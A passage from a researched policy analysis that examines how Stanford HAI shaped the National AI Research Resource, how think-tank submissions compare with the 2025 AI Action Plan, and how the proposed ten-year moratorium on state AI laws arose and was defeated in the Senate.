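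Stanford HAI's *Congress Gets Serious About Artificial Intelligence* (2021) states that the institute "had a role in shaping" the provision. Michael Sellitto, HAI's deputy director and a former White House official, said in the same article that HAI could "take some credit for the idea". He did not describe what HAI had done in Congress, and he acknowledged there was no funding yet.

HAI seems to deserve the credit. Six months before the law passed, when nobody knew whether the proposal would succeed, VentureBeat named HAI as the first to propose the cloud. Congress also created the planning body HAI had asked for, with members from government, universities and industry, though this is weak evidence on its own because Congress often sets up such bodies. HAI itself later made a more modest claim, describing Li and Etchemendy only as among the first to propose the cloud.

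NSF has also traced the idea to outsiders. Writing for the agency in *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators*, Bates says the concept began with "a letter to the research community". He does not say who wrote it. The description fits neither the joint letter nor the March 2020 call exactly, but he probably meant one of them.

The task force started work in June 2021 with Li as a member, so one of the scheme's main advocates helped to design it. In an opinion article for The Hill, she called the cloud "a good and necessary start". NSF reported that the task force, an official advisory committee, held 11 public meetings and twice asked for written comments.

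### HAI's blueprint and the official plan

HAI and Stanford Law School published a detailed blueprint, *Building a National AI Research Resource*, in October 2021, four months after the NAIRR Task Force started and 15 months before it finished. HAI also sent the task force comments on its interim report in July 2022. The table compares the blueprint with the task force's final plan, *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023).

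| Question | HAI's blueprint | Task force's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Who provides the computing? | Commercial cloud companies at first, paid through government credits, while the government tries out its own facilities | A mix of new and existing computers, mainly owned by outside providers |
| Who may use it? | University researchers first | Researchers and students at universities, nonprofits and federal agencies, and small firms with federal research funding |
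| Who governs it? | A federally funded research centre at first, perhaps a public-private partnership later | A federal agency and a steering committee of agencies, with an independent body running it from day to day |

HAI's proposal and the task force's plan both combine commercial and public computing, but the task force's plan admits more kinds of users and has a different governance structure. The similarity is hard to attribute to HAI's proposal, because Li took part in both projects and anyone designing such a scheme in 2021 would have considered both renting computers and building them. The case that HAI shaped the plan's details is therefore weaker than the case that it persuaded Congress to ask for a plan.

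The task force put the cost at $2.6 billion over six years. According to Federal News Network, most of this would go to the agencies contributing resources, and researchers could start using the system within 21 months if Congress provided enough money.

### Who stood to gain

Some critics of large technology companies opposed the cloud because they expected it to strengthen those companies. If the government paid for researchers' cloud credits, much of the money would go to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Amazon and Google had backed the bill, and Li had been chief scientist for AI at Google Cloud until 2018. The outside participants in HAI's blueprint included Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Free-market critics, by contrast, argued that the government should buy commercial credits and build nothing itself.

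HAI researchers replied to both groups in an article for The Hill, arguing that credits were the fastest way to give researchers access and that the government should meanwhile build public computers for the long term. This reply answers the free-market critics better than it answers the other group. Because credits are easy to renew and public computers need years of funding, the temporary arrangement could easily have become permanent.

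The universities also had an interest, since their researchers would use the computers and some of their supercomputing centres would probably run them. On this issue HAI came close to being a lobby group for universities. Sellitto answered that elite universities could probably fund ambitious projects themselves, whereas many other colleges could not. That makes Stanford's proposal less selfish, but elite universities would still have an advantage in competing for the largest allocations.

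One participant's institution did gain from NAIRR. Vince Kellen took part in the blueprint on behalf of the University of California San Diego and its CloudBank programme, which helps researchers pay for commercial cloud computing. In September 2026 NSF gave the university's supercomputer centre $35 million over five years to run NAIRR's operations centre, according to UC San Diego's *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (2026). San Diego and its partner, the University of Texas at Austin, had run national research computers for decades, so they would have been strong candidates whoever had written the blueprint.

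### A pilot with donated computing

Congress did not fund the task force's plan. NAIRR started because Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI gave NSF 90 days to launch a pilot. NSF's *Democratizing the future of AI R&D* (2024) announced the launch on 24 January 2024, four days before the deadline.

NSF could move that quickly because it used existing computers. It offered time on supercomputers such as Frontera in Texas and Delta in Illinois, and the Energy Department contributed its Summit machine. Companies including Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic provided computing, models or other services.

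The pilot served both famous scientists and small colleges. David Baker, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry, received 5,000 hours on a Texas supercomputer to model how proteins interact. Southern Oregon University, which has little computing power of its own, used the pilot to teach undergraduates the basics of machine learning. Its students resemble those Etchemendy had in mind when he spoke about Kansas.

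NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* reports more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students, with users in every state. NSF said the pilot had supported over 800 research projects by September 2026. Progress on data has been slower. In August 2025 NSF chose ten datasets to add to the pilot, a modest start given that the campaigners had hoped to open up the government's health records.

The critics had worried about public money going to technology companies, but there was little to send, and the companies were instead giving resources to the pilot. This made the pilot dependent on companies that can stop donating when they like, and students who learn on their products may become customers.

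### The CREATE AI Act

A president can start a pilot, but only Congress can give it a secure legal basis and budget. The CREATE AI Act would establish NAIRR in law. HAI's policy director, Russell Wald, urged Congress to pass it soon after its introduction in 2023. The bill got through a Senate committee in December 2024, too late for a vote before that Congress ended.

In March 2025, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Don Beyer, a Democrat, introduced a new version of the CREATE AI Act, *H.R. 2385* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025). Two senators from each party reintroduced the bill in the Senate on 29 April 2026, according to ASME's *Senate Reintroduces Bipartisan CREATE AI Act to Codify National AI Research Resource*. Nearly three years after the first version, the bill still had not become law. A broader AI bill described by UIDP, a group that connects universities with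 companies, would also write NAIRR into law.

The pilot survived Trump's revocation of the order that created it. His AI Action Plan of July 2025 aimed to give researchers more access to large-scale computing, and NSF responded by promising the next phase of NAIRR, Zhang (2025) reported for the American Institute of Physics. The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, but NSF is now making it permanent, according to Kelley (2026) in *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure*.

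### The gap between the plan and the money

The task force's $2.6 billion over six years averages about $433 million a year. Congress provided $30 million for fiscal year 2026, according to a University of Colorado budget summary, or about 7% of that average. Li had suggested even more than the task force, $1 billion to $10 billion a year for ten years, in *Stanford professor Fei-Fei on how a national research cloud would boost AI*.

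The $30 million understates what researchers receive because it excludes the companies' donations and the supercomputers NSF funds from other budgets. The operating budgets are more comparable. The task force wanted $55 million to $65 million a year for an operating body to coordinate providers, run a website and support users. The San Diego centre that runs NAIRR has much the same job and gets an average of $7 million a year, roughly an eighth as much.

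The Trump administration endorsed NAIRR in its Action Plan, but its budget requests would have cut NSF's funding by more than half. Before the plan appeared, the administration had asked Congress to cut NSF's 2026 budget by 56.9 percent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)*. NSF's request for that year promised to continue the pilot but still described it as a "proof of concept" for a possible full version. Congress rejected most of the cut, and the administration then asked for a 54.7 percent cut for 2027, AERA's *President's FY 2027 Budget Request Proposes Deep Cuts to Education Research* reports. NSF would struggle to expand NAIRR if it lost half its budget.

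NSF has found some money elsewhere, and in August 2026 it announced a $100 million programme of state and regional computing hubs that will work with NAIRR. In October the White House announced that 15 universities, mostly in the South, would share computing after investing $1 billion of their own money in AI (Gregory, 2026, *UK partners with regional universities in super intelligence computing consortium*), which is 33 times what Congress gave NAIRR for the year.

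After Trump told agencies in September 2026 to say "super intelligence" instead of AI, the university running the operations centre began to say that NAIRR stands for the National Architecture for Innovation, Research, and Resource-sharing. *Building the Future of AI Accessibility* (Hoke, 2026) uses this new name.

### Would academics have got the computers anyway?

Researchers would have got many of these computing resources without Stanford's campaign. NSF had funded academic supercomputers for decades, and CloudBank was already paying for commercial cloud time when the task force law passed. *U.S. law sets stage for boost to artificial intelligence research*, a *Science* article reprinted by the Lifeboat Foundation, described CloudBank's user base as tiny by design but likely to grow quickly. Through a separate programme, NSF is also paying for Horizon, a Texas supercomputer due to start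 work in 2026 with 100 times Frontera's capacity for AI.

Others were giving Congress similar advice. In August 2019, two months before Li and Etchemendy's first call, *A 20-Year Community Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Research in the US* recommended a "national AI infrastructure" open to academics. But its examples of shared resources were datasets, software and testbeds more than computing power. The roadmap was also not entirely independent of HAI, since Li was one of its organisers, according to ETCentric's *Industry Roadmap Outlines Path to Continued AI Dominance*.

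Congress was also interested in funding AI research. Senator Chuck Schumer proposed $100 billion for research and education in early November 2019, according to the Computing Community Consortium's *Policymakers Stress Urgent Need for U.S. Leadership in AI* (2019). Li and Etchemendy's essay had appeared two weeks earlier, so it is unlikely to have prompted his proposal. Britain was also planning a public research cloud, and Stanford HAI faculty complained to Biden that the British proposal was five times greater than the American one.

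Without HAI, the government would probably still have bought more computing for academics as AI became more important, but through NSF's ordinary programmes. HAI turned a general wish for more research funding into a specific, named proposal, and probably got Congress to order a plan for it in 2021 rather than some years later. The plan, which suggested starting with a pilot, was ready when Biden's staff wanted something for universities in the executive order.

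HAI had much less influence over the budget. Creating a task force costs very little, so members of Congress could support it without taking money from anything else. The plan needed $433 million a year while NSF's existing programmes were under threat, and neither the 22 universities nor the technology companies persuaded Congress to provide the money.

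## Think-tank submissions to the 2025 AI Action Plan

After revoking Biden's AI order, President Trump asked for a plan to replace it. More than 10,000 people and organisations, including many think tanks, sent in suggestions, and the White House published *America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025. Several think tanks said it contained their ideas. Their claims are easier to test than most, because the submissions are public and the plan's main author has described what he read and used. By his account, the submissions mattered less than the ideas he already had, some of which may have come from think tanks' earlier work.

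### One author and a short deadline

Trump ordered the plan on 23 January 2025. According to Mondaq, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) posted its request for comments on 6 February, with a deadline of 15 March. NITRD, the federal research office that collected the comments, lists 10,068 responses.

Dean Ball, who had criticised SB 1047 while at the Mercatus Center, wrote most of the plan as an adviser at OSTP. He told Lawfare that OSTP had offered him the job largely to lead the drafting. He had also advised the National Science Foundation on AI, according to the National Cryptologic Foundation's *Dean Woodley Ball*.

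In the Statecraft interview *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, Ball explained how he kept control of the text. He sent each agency only the passages that concerned it, which led to 20 to 40 separate negotiations instead of one large one. When agencies disagreed, he decided between them. Other White House offices saw the whole plan about a month before publication.

Ball said about 75 percent of the text was final by late April, so the comments had roughly six weeks after the deadline to influence most of it. He thought the White House was a poor place to develop new policies, saying "You have to come in with ideas fully baked," and had done most of his research before he joined.

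The plan has 30 objectives, each with recommended actions for federal agencies. Ball called it a "should" document, because it does not oblige agencies to do anything. Trump issued three executive orders with the plan, on data-centre permits, AI exports and ideological bias in the government's AI systems. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, points out that these orders do bind agencies.

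### What the comments asked for

The Institute for Progress (IFP) used AI to extract the recommendations from all 10,068 comments on the AI Action Plan. IFP's *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025) reports that individuals sent about 93 percent of the comments. Over 90 percent of the individuals' comments were very short and negative and made no real proposal, and about 95 percent concerned copyright.

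IFP then focused on 721 submissions from organisations, which contained 4,784 recommendations, an average of 6.6 each. It sorted the recommendations into 20 topics and grouped those that called for similar action. The AI probably misread some documents, and IFP had sent in its own submission, but neither problem is likely to change the overall pattern.

Copyright does not appear in the plan's 30 objectives, which AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) reproduces in full. The number of people who raised a subject therefore did not reliably predict whether Ball included it. He had limited the plan to what agencies could do with their existing powers and budgets, and copyright is mainly a matter for Congress and the courts.

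The organisations' shared requests did much better. IFP found groups of submissions that wanted the government to:

- fund the National AI Research Resource
- exempt more construction from environmental review
- lease federal land for data centres
- maintain a body of experts to test AI models
- develop location features for chips
- share intelligence with the officials who enforce export controls

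All six appear in the plan in some form, so any organisation that asked for them could say the White House had taken its advice.

### How many matches to expect

Suppose a think tank makes 20 requests, hundreds of other commenters make ten of the same ones, and the government adopts those ten. The think tank can announce that half its recommendations are in the plan, but the plan would have included them even if the think tank had sent nothing.

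The other ten requests are more informative. If each has a 5 percent chance of appearing in the plan by coincidence, the expected number of matches is 0.5, and the chance of three or more is about 1 percent. A think tank with 13 matches out of 20 would therefore have much better evidence of influence than one with ten, even though the totals are similar.

Even three unusual matches could be luck, because so many organisations took part. If all 721 had made ten unusual requests each, about eight would have had three or more matches by chance. Picking out those eight afterwards and asking how they persuaded the White House would be a mistake. The calculation assumes that chance matches are independent, but a drafter who shares a think tank's outlook may agree with it on many unusual points without reading its submission.

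The submission from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) shows the same pattern. Chilukuri, Depp and colleagues (2025), in *The Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Action Plan*, summarised it in 17 headline requests. On a generous reading, nine have a counterpart in the plan:

- faster construction of AI infrastructure
- promotion of American AI abroad
- better export controls
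- more security for AI companies and data centres
- more government expertise on advanced AI
- an approach to risk that favours innovation
- research on reliability
- screening of orders for synthetic DNA
- military use of AI

Almost anyone in Washington who worried about AI and China could have written that list. The plan contains none of three more specific requests from CNAS: a President's Council on Artificial Intelligence, regular talks with China through an existing working group, and an international declaration on AI in biotechnology.

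### Unusual requests and named mechanisms

Five other submissions cover much of the rest of the field. They came from IFP (2025), CSET, the Foundation for American Innovation, the free-market R Street Institute, and ITIF's Center for Data Innovation (2025). The table compares some of the requests, including one from CNAS, with the plan.

| Organisation | Request | Closest passage in the plan |
|---|---|---|
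| IFP | "Special Compute Zones" with fast permits for data centres, in return for strict security | Federal land for data centres, but no zones and no such bargain |
| IFP | Agencies should adopt each other's exemptions from environmental review | The same idea |
| IFP | Cash prizes for American open-source models, and free hosting for them | General support for open models, without either mechanism |
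| Chilukuri and colleagues at CNAS | A system for removing censorship from Chinese open-source models | Tests of Chinese models for censorship and propaganda |
| CSET | More federal money for AI research | Priority for AI research, with no amount |
| Center for Data Innovation | Adoption strategies for each sector, and full resources for the National AI Initiative Office | Work on standards in several sectors, led by another agency |
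| Foundation for American Innovation | Government should adopt AI as fast as the private sector does | A procurement "toolbox" and a programme for sharing AI tools between agencies |

The closest match is on environmental review. Under a 2023 law, an agency can adopt another agency's "categorical exclusions", which exempt whole types of project from detailed study. Both IFP and the plan recommended using this power for data centres. But Ball could have found this provision in the law without IFP. He told Wiblin in an 80,000 Hours interview that while drafting he often asked AI models for a "comprehensive menu of every statutory lever" on an issue.

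IFP also wanted a research effort on interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally, on the scale of the Human Genome Project, and suggested coordinating it through defence agencies. The plan gives an interpretability programme to DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. IFP's own analysis of the comments found a group of submissions asking for defence research money to make AI more reliable and easier to explain, so its proposal was less distinctive than it looks.

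Ball knew IFP's proposal on federal land and still had doubts. He told Statecraft that he was more comfortable with IFP's version than with others because Fist wanted builders to accept security conditions in exchange for the land. But he did not think a shortage of land was holding up data centres, and he worried about what the government might demand as their landlord. He had wanted to "turn down the volume" on the idea. Biden had already issued a long order on the subject, so the plan's passage on federal land probably reflects existing policy more than IFP's submission.

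Some of the plan's oddest ideas appear to have come from outside the consultation. In one passage, Ball recommended agreements to give the military priority access to commercial computing in a national emergency. He later said it sounded like an idea from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher known for a 2024 essay on AI and national security. Another passage supports "Focused-Research Organizations", temporary nonprofits that each build one scientific tool or dataset. The scientists Adam Marblestone and Samuel Rodriques had promoted them since 2020 through the Day One Project, now part of the Federation of American Scientists. The name is unusual enough to be good evidence that their work influenced the plan, but the idea had been circulating for years before the consultation.

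### What the think tanks claimed

Most think tanks were careful in how they linked their submissions to the plan. R Street Institute's *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China* says the plan "aligns closely" with the priorities in the institute's submissions, and quotes the plan's call for a "try-first" culture in American industry. The Foundation for American Innovation also approved of "try-first", and one of its authors linked the plan's measures on government adoption to his own submission. Neither think tank said it had caused anything in the plan, though a donor might easily conclude that it had.

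One comment in CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025), its researchers' annotation of the plan on the day of its release, is even easier to misread. Beside the passage on testing Chinese models for censorship, Michael Depp wrote that the government should go further and support efforts to release versions with the censorship removed. He added, "This mirrors a recommendation we submitted." He was referring to the further step, which the plan did not adopt.

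Ball himself gives the think tanks' submissions little credit. He told Statecraft that many comments were helpful but only a few were extremely useful. His example was specific advice on supplying power to data centres, and he did not say who sent it. He also learned from dairy farmers' groups, but left out an agriculture section because he found too few proposals he was sure of.

Ball may overstate how much he had worked out for himself, as authors often do. The lack of citations to think tanks is not conclusive either, because the notice on IFP's submission allowed the government to reuse its contents "without attribution".

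Think tanks could also have reached Ball earlier, through the research he did before he took the job. IFP's section on data centres summarised a longer series it had already published, CNAS drew on an earlier paper about Trump's first 100 days, and CSET based its advice on its existing research. If Ball read any of this work in 2024, it could have influenced him even if he never opened a submission. He also knew some of the people at these think tanks. His interviewer, an IFP employee, had played on the same trivia team and was among those he consulted about how to be effective in government. None of this shows that a particular idea came from IFP, but with that kind of access IFP hardly needed a public consultation to reach him.

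### Did the companies do better?

IFP found that the leading AI developers concentrated on deregulation, infrastructure and global engagement, and avoided ethics, civil rights and evidence of risks. Their priorities match the plan's three main parts almost exactly, which cover innovation (beginning with removing regulation), infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security.

This match is no better evidence of influence than the think tanks' matches were. Trump's January order was already titled "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", and Vice President JD Vance attacked heavy regulation at a summit in Paris in February. The companies knew what the administration wanted and had good reason to ask for it. They may have helped persuade Trump's team before the election, but their submissions are not evidence of that.

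The companies' more specific requests had mixed results. AI Progress (2025), a coalition whose members included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, emphasised copyright law in its submission, but the plan does not address copyright. OpenAI and Google also wanted federal law to override state AI laws, but the plan only asks agencies to consider a state's rules when awarding money. Anthropic wanted tighter export controls and government testing of models for security risks, which put it closer to CNAS and IFP than to its competitors.

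Think tanks wrote more about security and export controls than other organisations did. Export controls were the subject of 4 percent of all recommendations (194 of 4,784) and 10 percent of the plan's objectives (three of 30), so by this rough measure they got more attention in the plan than in the comments. But both parties had supported controls on China for years, so the subject would have been in the plan anyway.

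The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation also recommended using the government's AI testing institute to evaluate foreign models (ARI, 2025). Since two think tanks and an AI company wanted government testing too, none of the four can claim much individual credit for getting it into the plan.

### What agencies had done by August 2026

Putting a recommendation in the plan took the White House almost no effort, whereas carrying it out took staff, money and sometimes a dispute with another agency. Evidence that an agency acted is therefore more valuable than a recommendation's appearance in the plan, although it can't show where the idea came from. The Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) checked public records for the 103 recommendations it counted.

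| Status on 27 August 2026 | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Completed, in the sense of a public administrative output | 7 |
| Partly implemented | 54 |
| In progress | 9 |
| Not publicly verifiable | 33 |

In June, Ball had estimated the share done at 30 to 40 percent in The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*. His estimate included work in classified settings, which may account for some of the 33 that outsiders could not verify.

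Government testing was one of the requests that led to action. CAISI, the renamed US AI Safety Institute, published evaluations of the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, and worked with its British counterpart to assess the hacking abilities of a third, Kimi K3. The Wilson Center found no public evidence of how agencies were using the results. The procurement toolbox that the Foundation for American Innovation had welcomed is also in operation, but government auditors found that four agencies were not systematically collecting lessons from their AI purchases.

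IFP had asked for a pilot data centre secure enough to resist foreign governments. The plan instead called for new security standards for military and intelligence data centres, and by August 2026 a related document with basic recommendations had reached a first draft. The Energy Department came closer to IFP's bargain on federal land in September 2025, when it invited proposals for data centres at the Idaho National Laboratory and required each to include a security plan. But the department would probably have required one at a nuclear research site anyway. It had also identified 16 possible federal sites in April 2025, three months before the plan came out, so the plan can't have started that work.

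CNAS had raised the issue of DNA synthesis, and the plan demanded enforcement instead of relying on companies' assurances. A year later, the Wilson Center found no new enforcement mechanism. The plan also gave research the general support that CSET had sought, and the National Science Foundation announced a $400 million network of automated laboratories even though the administration was seeking budget cuts.

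The plan's influence was weakest at the top of the government. One of its main aims was to persuade other countries to build on American AI, but the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026 with about 90 minutes' notice, by Ball's account. *One year in, US security response tests AI Action Plan* (Whitford and Dress, 2026) also concluded that the White House had veered from the plan in its response to security vulnerabilities. Ball told The Cognitive Revolution that career officials and junior appointees were following the plan quite well, but that a cabinet secretary in a crisis does not stop to ask what it recommends. Getting a proposal into the plan therefore allowed a think tank to influence the people who run programmes, but not necessarily those who make the biggest decisions.

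## The attempt to bar state AI laws

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the ban on 1 July by 99 votes to 1, but President Trump and Republican leaders were trying again within months. Several commentators traced the idea to Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, the free-market think tank that later welcomed the AI Action Plan. Thierer had proposed a pause on AI regulation a year earlier, but the House bill would have restricted the states much more than his proposal.

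### What the House bill would have blocked

Brett Guthrie, the Republican chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, released the ban on 11 May 2025 as part of Trump's "One Big Beautiful Bill". Under its main clause, no state or local government could enforce "any law or regulation regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems for ten years (Hendrix, 2025, *US House Committee Advances 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Regulation*).

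The exceptions were hard to follow. As Zweifel-Keegan explains in *Policy analysis*, a state could still have enforced a law that treated AI like other technology doing a comparable job, or one that made AI easier to use. It could therefore have sued an employer under its ordinary civil rights law for using hiring software that discriminated, but it could not have enforced a rule requiring the makers of AI hiring software to test it for bias. The ban would have blocked much of Colorado's 2024 AI law, parts of most state privacy laws, and the safety duties that California adopted that September in SB 53.

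Republicans put the ban in a budget bill because such bills need only a simple majority in the Senate, where most others need 60 votes. But under the Senate's Byrd rule, members can strike provisions whose effect on the budget is "merely incidental". The committee therefore attached the ban to $500 million for new technology, including AI, at the Commerce Department. Zweifel-Keegan thought the committee was implying that conflicting state laws would slow the spread of the products the department wanted to buy, and expected critics to find this argument contrived.

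### The case for a pause, and against it

Supporters mainly worried that each state would write its own rules. Thierer (2025), in *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, counted more than 900 state AI bills by the end of March 2025, compared with 743 in all of 2024. Many of the bills defined basic terms differently, including "artificial intelligence". A large company can pay lawyers to work through the differences, but a start-up may not be able to. Thierer also argued that existing laws on fraud, discrimination and dangerous products covered most harms from AI.

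But most bills never become law. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, pointed out that few state AI laws were yet in effect. It also objected that the House would erase state protections without replacing them with federal ones.

Thierer wanted a pause to cover, at a minimum, state rules for the most powerful models, such as California's vetoed SB 1047. But these rules were the least likely to burden start-ups, since SB 1047 would have covered only the most expensive models. The argument about small firms is stronger against laws like Colorado's, which applied to ordinary businesses that used AI for important decisions.

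A writer for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) argued that while states are regulating AI, members of Congress can claim the system is working and avoid hard decisions. Barring state laws would remove that excuse, the writer said, and increase the pressure on Congress to write a good national law. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, made a similar argument, according to Broadband Breakfast. He hoped a pause would last "months, not years", but wanted to get everyone to negotiate.

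Ten years is an odd length for a pause on state AI laws that was meant to hurry Congress. Companies that dislike regulation would have had little reason to negotiate, since they would already have had what they wanted. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, pointed out that lawmakers had already stalled on social media safeguards for a decade.

State officials preferred a federal minimum that states could exceed. Tabin (2025) made this case for the National Conference of State Legislatures, arguing that states respond faster than Congress to new technology. Child-safety groups wanted states to remain free to regulate chatbots and sexual deepfakes. Thierer cited a law Congress had just passed against non-consensual deepfakes as evidence that Congress could act, but the law covered only one of the harms those groups worried about.

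### From R Street to the House

The R Street Institute published Thierer's essay *Getting AI policy right through a learning period moratorium* on 29 May 2024. Six days later, Thierer (2024) presented the moratorium idea to Congress's Joint Economic Committee and attached the essay to his testimony. On 3 April 2025, he sent a longer version to a working group of Guthrie's committee, which had asked for advice on privacy law and the growing number of state AI laws.

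On 8 May Senator Ted Cruz, chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, asked four technology executives whether they would support a "10-year learning period" on state AI regulation. Guthrie released the House text three days later. Zweifel-Keegan concluded from the timing that Republicans in the two chambers had been coordinating, and wrote that Cruz had adopted R Street's language.

The phrase "learning period" is good evidence that Cruz or his staff knew Thierer's work, though Thierer did not coin it. People in the space industry use it for a 2004 limit on safety rules for commercial human spaceflight, which Cruz had helped to extend in 2015 and which Thierer cited as a precedent. But Cruz applied the phrase to AI a year after Thierer had done so in an essay that reached Congress, so coincidence is unlikely.

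The House text itself resembles Thierer's essay much less.

| Question | Thierer's 2024 essay | House committee text, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose rules would it limit? | Federal, state and local | State and local |
| Which laws? | Mainly new ones | New and existing ones |
| How long would it last? | No length given | Ten years |
| What would it exempt? | Some traditional state matters, such as education, insurance and policing | Laws that treat AI like comparable technology or make it easier to use |
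| What would happen meanwhile? | Federal agencies would review their existing rules | No review required |

Thierer's pause would have restrained the federal government as well as the states, mainly to give officials time to learn which problems needed new rules. The House kept only the restraint on states. The essay also did not explain where the ten years came from. Cruz said that Congress had enacted a ten-year ban on internet taxes in 1998, but Zweifel-Keegan says the ban was originally set for three years. The committee may have chosen ten years to match the period over which it had to find budget savings.

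Consumer Choice Center's *A federal regulatory moratorium on state AI rules* quotes a later House version that limited the ban to AI "entered into interstate commerce". Thierer had written repeatedly about "interstate algorithmic commerce". But Congress gets much of its power over business from the Constitution's clause on interstate commerce, so any competent drafter could have added those words.

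Thierer said he had floated the idea in 2024 but had not written any of the language before Congress, according to a news story extracted in R Street Institute's *Love it or hate it, the AI moratorium will be back*. IAPP's *Competing Republican visions for tech policy in the 118th Congress* credits Guthrie with first proposing the provision. The New American's *Ban on AI State Regulation Removed From Big Beautiful Bill* quotes a Wall Street Journal report in which people familiar with the matter said that committee aides and some White House staff "saw an opportunity" shortly before the vote.

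Guthrie had also made up his mind about state regulation before R Street wrote to his committee. In March 2025 he said that the United States should not "regulate like Europe or California regulates", a remark Thierer quoted back to him approvingly. The committee had already approved the ban by 29 votes to 24 when Thierer testified to it later in May, so his testimony could at most help to defend the ban.

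Other groups supported the idea. The Abundance Institute and the libertarian Cato Institute also favoured a light national approach, and Americans for Tax Reform's *ATR backs Senate Commerce's AI moratorium* used Thierer's comparison with internet taxes. Groups that share a free-market outlook would probably agree on this without coordinating, much as Open Philanthropy's grantees might agree on AI risk.

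### What the companies wanted

Technology companies had been asking for something similar, including OpenAI and Google in their submissions on the AI Action Plan. In February, Matt Perault of Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm that had campaigned against SB 1047, published an article on how Congress and the states should divide the work of regulating AI. Thierer quoted it in his April letter to support the point about start-ups.

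Cruz's hearing suggests that the companies had not designed this particular ban. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that he was "not sure what a 10-year learning period means", but that one light federal approach "sounds great to me". The other three executives agreed. The companies wanted uniform federal rules, but they were happy to accept the House's offer of a decade without state rules and no promise of federal ones. In June the US Chamber of Commerce sent a letter supporting the ban on behalf of hundreds of businesses, according to Tech Policy Press' *The storm clouds looming past the state moratorium*. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called publicly for regulation instead.

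Politicians had been thinking about pre-emption, the displacement of state laws by federal law, before Thierer wrote his essay. When Governor Jared Polis of Colorado signed his state's AI law on 17 May 2024, he asked Congress to pre-empt "varied compliance burdens". A Republican Congress close to the technology industry would probably have tried to limit state AI laws in 2025 even without R Street. Thierer contributed the argument that Congress could block state laws first and decide on federal rules later. This meant Congress could act without first agreeing on national standards, which it had failed to do for years.

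### Broadband money

The House passed the bill on 22 May by a single vote. Few members had paid attention to the AI provision, and Guthrie admitted that "we didn't socialize it" enough among Republicans. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican whose opposition would have defeated the bill, later said she would have voted against it had she known about the provision, as RealClearMarkets' *Let the States Teach the Federal Government How to Regulate AI* (2025) recounts.

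In the Senate, Cruz's committee had to make the ban comply with the Byrd rule. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reports that in early June the committee tied the ban to BEAD, a federal programme that pays for internet connections in places without good service. Each state would formally have a choice, but a state that wanted the money would have to stop enforcing its AI laws.

Later drafts appeared to limit the condition to states that took a share of $500 million in new funding. But the Institute for Law & AI found that a state that accepted any of this money could lose all the BEAD money the government had already committed to it if the Commerce Department later decided that the state had broken the condition, even unintentionally. The prospect was especially unpleasant for rural states, many of them Republican.

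On Sunday 29 June Cruz reached a compromise with Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state had passed a law in 2024 to protect musicians from AI imitations of their voices. They cut the pause to five years and exempted laws on subjects such as child safety and voices and likenesses, provided those laws did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Blackburn withdrew from the deal late on Monday. She said the provision could let large technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives", according to R Street Institute's *AI moratorium removed from ‘Big, Beautiful Bill’ in 99-1 Senate vote*. Thierer had defended the compromise as much needed.

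The Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban early on Tuesday, during a session that Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now* says lasted 27 hours. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep the ban. Cruz himself voted to remove it because he had lost Blackburn's support and could no longer win. The result therefore greatly exaggerates the opposition. Two days earlier, both sides had thought the provision might pass.

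### Who defeated it

Opposition to the ban was unusually broad. More than 140 organisations, from universities to trade unions, had signed an open letter against it, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why both sides are right and wrong about a moratorium*. Mintz's *Senate Strikes 10-Year State Law Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill* (2025) records that state attorneys general and civil rights groups lobbied against it.

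Democrats were not going to vote for Trump's budget bill, so the outcome depended on Republicans. The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025) reports that Republicans who objected to the ban talked about deepfakes, jobs and states' rights. Cheddar's *How a rift over regulation doomed the big bill's ban* attributes the ban's defeat to a wing of the party that distrusts large technology companies. The Verge's *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium* reports that on the Monday before the vote, the conservative lawyer Mike Davis phoned Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and asked to take over the first hour of Bannon's *War Room* programme to attack the ban. Bannon disliked the ban too, but his show normally urged Republicans to vote for Trump's bills.

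Think tanks that opposed the ban probably mattered less. The Center for American Progress had little hope of persuading Republican senators. The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, was better placed to persuade them, and published polling that found far more voters against the ban than for it. The poll made it somewhat easier for nervous Republicans to oppose the ban, but Blackburn's reasons for opposing it dated back years.

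AI safety groups had also opposed the ban. On the Monday, when Blackburn's deal with Cruz still stood, one observer, who wrote Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*, said that the AI safety movement kept "losing every single major policy fight". The ban was defeated less than 24 hours later. The movement's work had not changed overnight, so its share of the credit should not depend much on which of those two days one looks at.

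### Money on both sides

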